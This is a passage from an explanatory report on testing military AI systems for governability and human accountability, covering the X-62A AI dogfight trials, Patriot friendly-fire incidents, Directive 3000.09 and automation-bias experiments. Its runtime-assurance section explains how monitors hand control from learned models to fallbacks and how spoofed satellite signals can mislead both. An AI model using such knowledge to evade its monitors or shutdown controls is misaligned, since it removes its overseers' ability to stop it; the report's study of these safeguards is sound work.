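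The head of Central Command said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. The Defense Intelligence Agency also skipped the more thorough third phase of its own review. Officials quoted by Egypt Independent disagree about whether that phase could have gone ahead alongside the Pentagon's investigation.

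### Why good records did not protect the school

A full set of logs might let an investigator trace the error from the label to the missile and identify who could have stopped it, but the logs would not have stopped the missile. The analyst's 2019 note was accurate and written seven years in advance, but it had no effect because nobody had to consult it before approving the target.

Some users reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, which is a different failure of traceability. If the report is right, they misunderstood what the system did, and perfect logs would not have corrected them. A model card listing the checks Maven did not perform might have helped if they had read it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that using AI to copy existing military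 tasks could speed up such errors.

Records can prevent an error only if someone has to act on them in time. For example, software could hold back any target whose newest image is more than 90 days old until an analyst has looked at a fresh one. Testers could plant 59 outdated entries in an exercise run at wartime pace and count how many reached the strike list. If the unit caught all 59, and the entries were varied enough to count as independent trials, testers could be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of such entries. On a day with 1,000 targets, 20 of them outdated, a unit that caught exactly 95% of outdated entries would still miss one on average.

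## Governable: detecting and stopping unintended behaviour

A check that finds an outdated target helps only if a person or system can stop the attack in time. The governable principle calls for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Disengaging a system means ending its control, as when a pilot switches off an autopilot and flies on, while deactivating it means shutting it down altogether.

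A system can be reliable without being governable. A homing missile might hit its intended target 99 times in 100 but be impossible to call back after launch. Conversely, a delivery robot might get lost every day but stop within a second of an operator's command. Better navigation would make the robot more reliable but no easier to stop, so testers need separate evidence of reliability and governability.

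An operator at a console can stop a system only if they notice the problem, have the authority to act and have a control that works in time. In its operational test manual, the Department of Defense therefore has testers evaluate how well users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, and how quickly the system responds to those users. An automatic cut-out could also satisfy the governable principle.

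### The time available to intervene

After a fault begins, someone or something has to detect it, decide to intervene and send a command, which then takes time to work. The intervention succeeds if:

detection time + decision time + command time + effect time < time to harm

Suppose an uncrewed supply truck leaves its route and heads for a camp 150 metres away at five metres a second. Elsewhere, an automatic air-defence gun mistakes a friendly helicopter for an attacking drone and will open fire in five seconds. Nobody can recall the shells, so the deadline is the moment of firing. These invented budgets are in seconds:

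| | Truck with remote operator | Gun with human operator | Gun with automatic monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Decision | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Command | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Effect | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 14.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Time to harm | 30.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Margin | 16.0 | −1.5 | 4.0 |

The gun has a trained operator and a working off switch, yet the operator is 1.5 seconds too late. A faster data link could save at most 0.2 seconds. Making the gun wait two seconds longer before firing would leave a margin of half a second, but a real drone flying at 50 metres a second would come 100 metres closer during those two seconds. The army could also require the operator's approval for every shot. If the operator then decided too slowly, a drone would get through, but the helicopter's crew would not be killed.

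The sample governable claim for the reconnaissance drone's recogniser allows 10 seconds for a warning and five seconds for switching off, but sets no limit on how long the analyst may take to decide. The recogniser could therefore pass every trial even if analysts hesitated for a minute and a patrol set off after a false flag.

### What testers measure

Dangerous faults may be too rare to wait for, so testers cause them deliberately, for example by blinding an autonomous truck's camera or feeding the truck a false position. They need instruments that record when the fault began, because the operator's screen shows only when the system detected it.

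For detection, they measure the share of faults that the system or operator notices, and the delay. If the truck's operator usually notices in six seconds but takes 25 seconds once in every 20 trials, the average is only about seven seconds. But the whole intervention takes 33 seconds in the slow trials, which is too long, so the share of trials in which it finishes in time is a more useful figure than the average. Separate limits for each step can also mislead. If four steps each meet their limit in 99% of trials, up to 4% of trials could still include a failure.

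To measure how operators make decisions, testers need typical operators doing their usual work, with no warning of when a fault will occur. The testers record both wrong and slow decisions, including cases in which an operator relied too heavily on the machine's advice.

Testers measure how long a stop command takes to arrive under jamming and heavy radio traffic. They also cut the link to see what the system does. A truck, for example, might expect a signal from its operator every second and stop after missing three. At 5 metres per second, it would travel 15 metres before it began to brake. The rule could also let an enemy with a jammer halt a whole convoy. Other systems might return home, land or finish their current task. The right response may vary during a mission, so testers should cut the link at different points, including the worst moments.

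The effect time ends when the system is safe, which may be well after the screen shows "off". A truck must have stopped, and a gun must have no firing order left in its queue. An aircraft needs something to keep flying it after its AI controller disengages.

Testers also count false shutdowns. Suppose a unit's 20 drones fly a total of 100 hours a day. If dangerous faults occur once every 10,000 hours and the monitor trips falsely once every 100 hours, the unit will see, on average, one false shutdown a day and one real fault every 100 days. Operators may start to ignore or disable the monitor. A false shutdown can also be dangerous, for example if it stops an air-defence gun from firing during an attack.

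### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance pairs a complex controller, usually a learned model, with a simpler fallback. A monitor watches the system as it runs and hands control to the fallback when it detects signs that the learned model is no longer dependable. The Department of Defense's developmental guidebook describes this as a common design choice when a model's worst errors would be intolerable. The monitor might check whether the system is in a situation that was rare in training, whether the model's input or output is outside the range seen in training, and whether a tiny change in the input would sharply alter the output.

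Engineers can rarely prove much mathematically about a large learned model, but they may be able to prove that a small monitor and fallback keep the system within set limits, whatever the model does.

For example, a drone that can hover might have to stay out of a no-fly zone. Its top speed is 20 metres a second and its fallback can brake at four metres per second squared, so it needs 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. If the monitor takes up to half a second to detect the danger and switch to the fallback, the drone can travel up to another 10 metres. An allowance of five metres for error in its measured position brings the total to 65 metres.

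The engineers have to prove that the monitor always hands control to the fallback while the drone is still at least 65 metres from the zone by the monitor's own measurement. They also have to prove that the fallback can stop the drone within 50 metres, whatever state the drone is in when the fallback takes over. Both proofs depend on assumptions about wind, weight, brakes and sensors, which testers have to check on the real aircraft.

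The department also wants evidence that the fallback performs the mission adequately and that switching works in both directions. A drone near the limit could otherwise switch back and forth several times a second. Engineers might prevent this by returning control to the learned model only when the drone is 100 metres away. If the fallback is a person, testers have to consider their attention, fatigue and reaction time. Testers must also look for harmful interactions between the parts and check that the whole arrangement works with the power and cooling available.

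Runtime assurance is less reliable when the monitor and the learned model depend on the same sensors. Suppose the model makes one dangerous error every 100 hours, the monitor misses one error in 1,000, and the fallback fails one time in 1,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous error gets through about once every 50,000 hours. But if a tenth of the errors come from a false satellite-navigation signal that also misleads the monitor, one gets through about every 1,000 hours.

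The method works best for dangers that can be detected by measuring simple quantities such as height, speed and distance. A monitor can keep a drone out of a village, but no simple, provably correct program can tell a tank from a tractor. If such a program existed, the army could use it instead of the learned recogniser.

### AI pilots in the X-62A

The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, have tested learned controllers in the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 fighter modified to imitate other aircraft. It can run experimental flight software and switch back to its normal controls, on a pilot's command or automatically when the aircraft exceeds set limits. In December 2022, AI software flew it for more than 17 hours over Edwards Air Force Base in California.

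DARPA announced in April 2024 that, between December 2022 and September 2023, the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023 the AI flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. It began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finally flew nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. DARPA did not disclose who won. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off, but DARPA said they never had to do so during the dogfights.

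If the closing speed was 1,200 miles an hour, the aircraft would have covered the 2,000 feet between them in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot who waited until they were that close to react to a mistake would probably have been too late, so the aircraft had to be on separate paths before then. Starting with gentler manoeuvres let the team look for faults while the pilots still had time to correct them.

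The tests showed that a learned controller can fly a fighter in close combat under supervision, but there were too few to show that it seldom needs intervention. Even if all 21 flights had included dogfights, used identical software and needed no intervention, they would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 13% of such flights need one. In fact, the software kept changing. Deliberate trials are also needed to show that a switch works, because leaving it unused provides no evidence that it does. An uncrewed fighter would be harder to govern, because any human command would have to cross a radio link and nobody aboard could take over.

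### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The policy covers both, and AI in either kind must follow all five principles. It does not cover unarmed platforms such as the reconnaissance drone.

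Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this does not require a person to control every shot. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a human could assess the surroundings and deploy a weapon that then operates on its own.

Each weapon must also complete an engagement within a time, an area and other limits that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. For example, a commander might send an armed drone to attack radars within a four-square-kilometre area for 20 minutes. If it has found none when the time runs out, it must stop or request new orders, and if jamming blocks the request, it must stop. Testers could check this by moving the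 target across the boundary, cutting the link just before the deadline and falsifying the drone's position. A drone with a false position might leave the permitted area without detecting that it had left.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, with the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Before development, they check that the design allows for human judgement, respects the limits on engagements and accounts for risks to non-targets. They also check the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need evidence that crews can use the weapon properly and switch its functions on and off, that engineers can reprogram it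 quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures.

The testing rules apply whether or not a weapon needs these reviews. Tests must include realistic conditions, an adaptive enemy, and analysis of unexpected behaviour that emerges when parts interact. After the initial operational test, any change needs further testing to confirm that it has not weakened critical safety features. Testers also look for new operating states, such as a new search mode. A software update that let the armed drone go from searching to attacking without confirming the target might require another operational test of the whole system.

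Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews. They include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles, when attacks are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. To count as operator-supervised, a weapon must let its operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The air-defence gun in the example would not meet this condition with a human operator alone, because the operator could not use the off switch in time.

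The public knows little about how strict the reviews are. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the review required by the directive's 2012 version. When asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Under the defence act for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver and explain it (Basumallik et al.).

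### Proposals to write the rules into law

The 2023 directive was still in force in July 2026, but Congress was considering whether to put much of it into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included the review process in its draft defence act for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also require ways to intervene in or stop a system's operation, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of how the system selected targets. A new repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would help testers choose which faults to reproduce.

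The draft largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill's requirements closely resemble the five principles, although it replaces the commitment to minimise unintended bias with one to ensure accuracy. It also requires human operators to be able to detect unintended consequences, an ability the 2020 principle assigns to the AI, and to keep a means of disengaging or deactivating the system. An automatic monitor without a human override would therefore not meet the bill's requirements.

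Approvals under the bill would last three years, which would force the Pentagon to review old systems again. But a "substantially similar" variant would share the original's approval, and a retrained model can look similar in its documentation and still make different mistakes.

The bill's exemptions go further than those in the directive. They cover operator-supervised defences against fast or massed attacks. They also cover weapons that nobody continuously monitors, if the Secretary finds them safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objects within 30 days. Exempt weapons would not have to meet the bill's testing requirements or its requirement that a human have a means of stopping them. The directive's testing rules would still apply to them, but the Pentagon can change a directive without a vote in Congress.

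Other senators introduced narrower bills that month. Mark Kelly's *S. 4682* (U.S. Senate, 2026) concerned human judgement in the use of force, and Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) concerned design and safety requirements. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that the House's early draft of the defence act updated the policy on autonomous weapons without strengthening human oversight. Small Wars Journal (2026) quoted an expert, Tsotniashvili, who called writing the directive into law necessary but insufficient and wanted more specific rules to make oversight "meaningful rather than ceremonial". In early December, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) was still a bill.

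### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Patriot crews could stop an engagement, yet their batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. When one battery tracked one of these aircraft, a British Tornado, the crew saw a symbol for an anti-radar missile coming straight at them. The Tornado did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course. Their training had covered generic threats but not how to recognise false alarms. Their communications equipment had not arrived from the United States, so they relied on a neighbouring battery to contact headquarters and had a poorer picture of the airspace.

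A minute was ample time to cancel the launch, and a better off switch would not have helped. The intervention failed because the crew had no indication that the classification was wrong.

The day after the Tornado's loss, a US F-16 pilot whose instruments warned of a hostile radar fired a missile at what turned out to be a Patriot battery. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, the battery was in automatic firing mode and only the standby setting of its launchers kept it from firing. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". Those involved expected to make another decision before firing, but the order had removed the last safeguard and the battery fired at once.

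The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. This way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles in the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The roughly 60 Patriot units in the field could together have had up to 2.5 million chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. Three mistakes in 2.5 million chances would be an error rate of about one in 800,000, so even a very accurate classifier could have killed friendly crews.

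The panel recommended giving operators more control, which might have saved White. To save the Tornado's crew, the Patriot operators would also have needed independent information to check the machine against. A realistic test would mix false missile tracks with real ones among thousands of friendly flights, and count how often crews cancelled mistaken engagements in time. The current directive would probably exempt a Patriot battery defending a base against missiles from senior review, so this kind of test would be the main check on whether its crew could stop it in practice.

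## Responsible: human judgement and accountability

Someone can stop a governable system, but that person still has to decide when to do so and answer for the decision. Under the responsible principle, defence personnel are expected to exercise appropriate judgement and care, and to remain responsible for their AI. The Defense Innovation Board's 2019 wording included responsibility for "outcomes", so a commander who used a well-tested system carefully would still have to answer for a harm nobody could have foreseen, even if nobody punished her. The Pentagon dropped that word, so she could now argue that she does not have to answer for the harm.

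The "appropriate" level of human judgement is deliberately not fixed. The Board quotes a 2016 statement in which US diplomats explained that it depends on what the weapon does, how its operator controls it, how close civilians are and what the mission is. Each programme therefore has to define appropriate judgement for its own system before anyone can test for it.

### Four senses of responsibility

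Suppose the drone's recogniser flags a tractor as an armoured vehicle. The analyst accepts the flag, a commander orders artillery fire, and the farmer dies. People who ask who was responsible may mean several things.

Causal responsibility concerns what contributed to the death, which here includes the model's error, the analyst's decision, the commander's order and the developer's lack of tractor images. A machine can be a cause, so finding the causes does not settle which person should answer for the death. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy brief, uses the term "distributed agency" for arrangements in which people and machines share in choosing and acting.

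Role responsibility comes with a job. The analyst has a duty to check flags, the commander to confirm targets and the programme manager to buy a system that works. They have these duties before anything goes wrong, and can neglect them even if no one is hurt.

Legal accountability means having to explain a decision to an authority that can impose a penalty. The Board regards AI systems as tools that cannot bear legal duties, so people or institutions have to be accountable. A service member may face military justice, and the United States is responsible as a state for its forces' violations of international law. A supplier may avoid accountability because the government protects some defence companies from claims by third parties. The Board warned that this protection could encourage some companies to take more risks.

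The quality of a person's judgement is separate from all of these. An analyst may examine an image carefully and still accept a convincing false flag, or may accept a correct flag without looking at the image. A single result does not show whether the analyst took appropriate care, but a trial with many cases can.

The Board also wanted the Pentagon to assign responsibility early, because organisations often work out who was responsible only after something has gone wrong. It placed the people who design, buy and test a system in the first layer of responsibility, ahead of the commanders and operators who use it in combat. Testers are therefore responsible for the quality of their testing.

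### Can a test assure accountability?

The argument that AI can weaken accountability starts from the premise that people are accountable only for what they can control. It makes little sense to hold analysts accountable for an attack if the guns fire half a second after the recognition system flags a target, because the analysts have no time to intervene. Some control is assumed even when a ship's captain loses command over a collision that happened while the captain was asleep, which seems to contradict the premise, because the captain trained the crew and organised the watch.

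Control in turn requires understanding, time and authority. The Board similarly wrote that commanders and operators need information about how a system behaves, relevant training, intelligence and situational awareness before anyone can hold them responsible. It compared this with consent, which must be voluntary, intentional and informed. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since a commander who meets all of them can still be careless.

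Testers can measure the conditions. Time is the easiest, because they can compare how long a proper check takes with how long the unit's pace allows. They can assess understanding by asking users to predict what a system will do. Authority is harder to measure, because an analyst may have written permission to reject any flag but also know that officers dislike analysts who slow them down. Testers can have a senior officer press for a quick answer during an exercise and see whether analysts still object, though the pressure will be weaker than in a real battle.

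If these premises hold, testing can show whether the person who will be held accountable for a decision can actually control it.

The Department of Defense seems to disagree. Its guidebook for developmental testers states that accountability for the use of AI-enabled systems "is not a T&E [test and evaluation] function". It adds that test findings about risks and limitations can help leaders make informed choices about using a system.

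The guidebook is right that testers cannot appoint the responsible commander or decide who is guilty, because those are matters for the chain of command and the law. If testers could settle accountability, a commander might also use a passed test as an excuse.

A trial can show that people cannot do a job for which they will be held accountable. If 18 out of 20 trained analysts miss a planted error in the time allowed, it is hard to justify blaming another analyst for missing a similar error in combat. More of the responsibility belongs to whoever read that result and kept the same time limit. Similarly, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) attributes errors made under procedures that tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants to decisions higher up the organisation, not to operator bias.

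If 18 of the 20 analysts catch the error, the result suggests that people like them can exercise judgement under those conditions, but a particular officer may still fail to do so on a particular day.

The Department of Defense requires operational testers to evaluate all five principles, so they cannot leave this one entirely to others. They can reconcile this requirement with the guidebook by evaluating whether users are able to exercise judgement, and leaving commanders and lawyers to decide who is accountable for the system's use.

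### Testing people and machines together

A human-machine team consists of a system and the people who work with it. The Department of Defense recommends a framework from CDAO with 13 concepts for testing such teams, including workload, trust, usability and the quality of training.

To test whether analysts understand a recogniser, testers can show them a scene and ask what the recogniser will do before revealing its answer. Testers need to score predictions separately on the cases where the recogniser fails. Otherwise, if the recogniser is right 95% of the time, an analyst who always predicts that it will be right will also score 95% without understanding it. Testers also check whether users know which conditions, such as snow, limit the system.

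Testers measure workload in normal conditions and during surges, as far as safety allows. They can use questionnaires, track eye movements, or give analysts a second task and see when their performance on it drops. The department advises against relying on self-reports to measure how well people understand the situation, since analysts who missed a vehicle cannot report that they missed it.

Reliance is calibrated when people depend on a system as much as its performance justifies. If 95% of the recogniser's flags are correct over farmland but only 70% over woods, calibrated analysts will check its flags more carefully over woods. Testers compare what users do in each place with how well the system works there, because a questionnaire asking whether users trust the recogniser would not show whether they make this adjustment.

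Testers can measure reviewers' judgement directly by inserting known errors into the normal stream of outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. They also have to count the correct outputs that reviewers reject, because someone who rejected everything would catch every error. The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones. People easily notice a bus labelled as a tank, but camouflage or poor lighting that caused the model's error may also mislead the reviewer.

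If half the outputs in a trial are wrong, participants will probably be more suspicious than they would be in service. But at a realistic error rate of 5%, each participant has to review about 200 outputs to see ten errors.

The department wants testers to use representative users to judge the quality of training, rather than engineers, contractors or handpicked "golden" crews. It also suggests evaluating users again after the system is fielded, since people often become less engaged as AI takes over their tasks. CDAO found no off-the-shelf way to measure the effect of a system's explanations or to detect unexpected behaviour arising from interaction between people and machines.

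### How much a reviewer adds

*Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) summarises a session at an international summit in Seoul. It observes that many systems depend on a human to fix the machine's errors, but that testers generally don't check whether this works. It adds that people often forget the opposite risk, that the human will overrule a correct machine.

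Consider a model that labels 1,000 buildings as military or civilian and gets 5% wrong. Reviewers who catch 60% of the 50 errors leave 20, while reviewers who catch 20% leave 40. The overall result also depends on how many correct labels they change. If *e* is the model's error rate, *c* is the share of errors that reviewers catch and correct, and *w* is the share of correct labels that they wrongly change, then:

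final error rate = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *w*

| Correct labels that reviewers wrongly change | Wrong labels if they catch 60% of errors | Wrong labels if they catch 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 40 |
| 2% | 39 | 59 |
| 4% | 58 | 78 |

Without review, 50 labels would be wrong. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors improve the result only if they wrongly change fewer than about 3.2% of the correct labels. For reviewers who catch 20%, the limit is about 1.1%. These figures weight all errors equally, although labelling a clinic as a barracks is probably far worse than the reverse.

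A less accurate model can be the better purchase. Helmer and colleagues pointed out that a system whose AI is 90% reliable could perform better overall than one whose AI is 95% reliable, if people corrected its mistakes more effectively. In the building example, a model with a 10% error rate would leave 20 wrong labels if reviewers caught 80% of its errors and changed no correct labels. The more accurate model would leave 40 if reviewers caught only 20% of its errors.

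Improving the model can also weaken the reviewer's role. Suppose the model's error rate falls to 1% and, because mistakes are now rare, reviewers catch only 20% of them. In 1,000 labels, they would correct two of the ten errors. If they also wrongly changed 1% of the correct labels, they would add about ten new errors, leaving 18 wrong labels in total. The army's labels would still be better than before, but without the reviewers, whom it holds responsible for the results, only ten would be wrong.

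The army could then send reviewers only the cases the model is uncertain about, or give them independent evidence to check. If it changed nothing, it could still hold a reviewer accountable, but the reviewer's judgement would make the labels worse.

### Tens of participants and thousands of cases

Testers can run a model on thousands of stored images overnight, but trials with people are much smaller. Helmer and colleagues put the realistic maximum for most systems at tens of participants. They considered this mismatch an unsolved problem because AI tends to need far more test cases than humans can work through.

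Sample size has a large effect on confidence in a measured rate. Suppose 20 analysts each see one planted error and 12 of them catch it. The measured catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. A model that gets 6,000 out of 10,000 independent cases right also scores 60%, with an interval from 59% to 61%.

Showing each analyst ten errors would produce 200 decisions, but decisions by the same person are correlated, as are video frames from a single pass. At a correlation of 0.2, the 200 decisions are equivalent to about 71 independent ones, and the margin of error is about plus or minus 11 percentage points. Recruiting more analysts would reduce that margin more than collecting extra decisions from the same ones.

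Small trials can identify a very poor screen design, but they may not show which of two decent designs is better. About 20 independent decisions per group are usually enough to distinguish a design with which analysts catch 60% of errors from one with which they catch 20%. Distinguishing 60% from 50% takes about 380 per group.

Model updates make the shortage worse. A new version may make different mistakes, and users may catch a different share of them. Participants in the first trial now know that testers plant errors, and there may be few other trained users to recruit. Helmer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was not yet a validated way to replace human participants with simulated users.

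### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. The Patriot crews' trust in their software in 2003 is a well-known example. Algorithm aversion means rejecting automated advice when following it would be better. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes did this in 1988 when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655, after the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as a civilian airliner.

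Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both tendencies in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training.

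Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. They concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, their measure counts changes of answer after both good and bad advice, so the 25% is not a rate of automation bias.

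The participants were also poor at the task, getting an average of 2.65 out of five practice aircraft right, hardly better than tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing may be sensible to follow an adviser described as well tested, but a trained aircraft spotter would have better reasons to disagree.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer themselves. When the AI contradicted their first answer in these rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the members of the public.

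Those percentages include cases where the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%, do not overlap.

Cadets were no better at accepting good advice. In 44.4% of all disagreements, the AI was right and the cadet rejected its answer, compared with 45.1% for the public. Some of them may have been confident in their own answer, without distrusting AI in particular. Either way, training people to resist bad advice would not necessarily make them accept good advice.

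The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested and trained. Their reliance therefore depended partly on what they heard about its testing. This is reasonable if the description is accurate, but an exaggerated test report could cause automation bias.

The experiment does not establish that West Point's training made the difference, because the cadets were volunteers, were better at identifying aircraft, and took part three years later than the public. They also could only accept or reject advice, so the researchers could not measure how often people miss a danger because the system gives no warning.

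*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, comes closer to real targeting, with two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI targeting system. According to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more likely to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI, especially when many civilians were at risk. More detailed information removed this difference. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

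Equal approval rates do not show that the approvals were right. To find out whether detailed information improved judgement, testers would also need to include bad recommendations and count how many people rejected them.

A reader commenting below Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, wondered whether the study's participants had behaved differently because researchers were watching. The reader cited reports that many Israeli operators had approved suggestions from Lavender, a system that searched databases for suspected combatants in Gaza, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues believe that early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders had accepted. If so, the important judgement was the commanders' choice of those levels, which an experiment on individual operators would not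 examine.

Shereshevsky is more worried about scale than about automation bias. In his example, a human-led process finds 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 in a day. One reviewer working a ten-hour shift would have 12 minutes for each. Armed forces don't have to attack lawful targets, and they often hold back for moral or practical reasons. A trial that scores each approval as correct or incorrect would not detect the loss of that restraint, because all 50 targets could be lawful.

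An Australian experiment by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, found that AI made no detectable difference. In the experiment, 81 trainee officers played a gunner protecting colleagues. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot an approaching stranger. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those from image-recognition software.

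In one series, participants made the correct decision much less often when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle. Labels, whether correct or wrong, had no measurable effect on their accuracy. The researchers had warned participants that labels could be inaccurate, so participants may have ignored them. With only 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

Dobos and colleagues discuss a slower danger, moral deskilling, in which people who repeatedly leave ethical decisions to a system lose the ability to make them. No experiment lasting a few minutes could detect this. To check for it, an army could test the same operators each year on difficult decisions made without the system and compare the results.

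Military experiments may find less automation bias than people expect partly because of who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their real jobs, as they did in all four studies that found none. Testers therefore have reason to insist on representative users, since convenient volunteers could make a system look more dangerous than it is.

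Experts may still miss errors that take effort to correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. This matters for language models, but none of the four military and security experiments had participants check such a model's output. An analyst can compare an AI system's flag with the picture in seconds, but checking a model's summary of 40 intelligence reports might mean reading all 40. Testers should therefore measure separately how often people catch errors in such summaries, giving them the original reports and the same deadline that analysts would have in service.

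## Lawful use and the principles of other militaries

A reviewer can study every image carefully and still approve an unlawful attack. None of the Pentagon's five principles mentions the law, although US forces must obey it anyway. NATO put lawfulness first among the six principles in its 2021 AI strategy. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets out five principles. India launched its framework for Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) on 17 October 2024, according to The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* (2024). OEM Update's *India introduces Trustworthy AI framework for defence reliability and security* (2024) lists the framework's five principles.

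| Subject | United States | NATO | United Kingdom | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | No separate principle | Lawfulness | A duty alongside the principles | No separate principle |
| People | Responsible | Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility; human-centricity | No separate principle |
| Understanding | Traceable | Explainability and traceability | Understanding | Transparency |
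| Bias | Equitable | Bias mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation | Fairness |
| Performance | Reliable | Reliability | Reliability | Reliability and robustness; safety and security |
| Control | Governable | Governability | Part of responsibility | No separate principle |
| Privacy | No separate principle | No separate principle | No separate principle | Privacy |

NATO's list of principles is the closest to the American one and serves as a baseline for member states, some of which already had their own. The alliance also set up a review board to put the principles into practice. In 2024 the board was developing a certification standard, which could let one ally rely on another's tests.

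India's list differs most from the others. It includes privacy, which evaluators might test by trying to make a model reveal names or medical records from its training data. None of its five headings requires that people be able to switch a system off, though the detailed guidelines that accompany the framework may.

### Differences that change a test

NATO's and Britain's reliability principles mention robustness, but the Pentagon's does not. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on military AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), defines robustness as handling inputs outside the intended design and responding appropriately. The drone's recogniser is not meant for snow, so an American tester could leave snow out of a reliability test, while a British tester would have to show that the recogniser behaves safely in snow, for example by warning the analyst.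 American testers might also fly the drone over snow, but as a test of governability.

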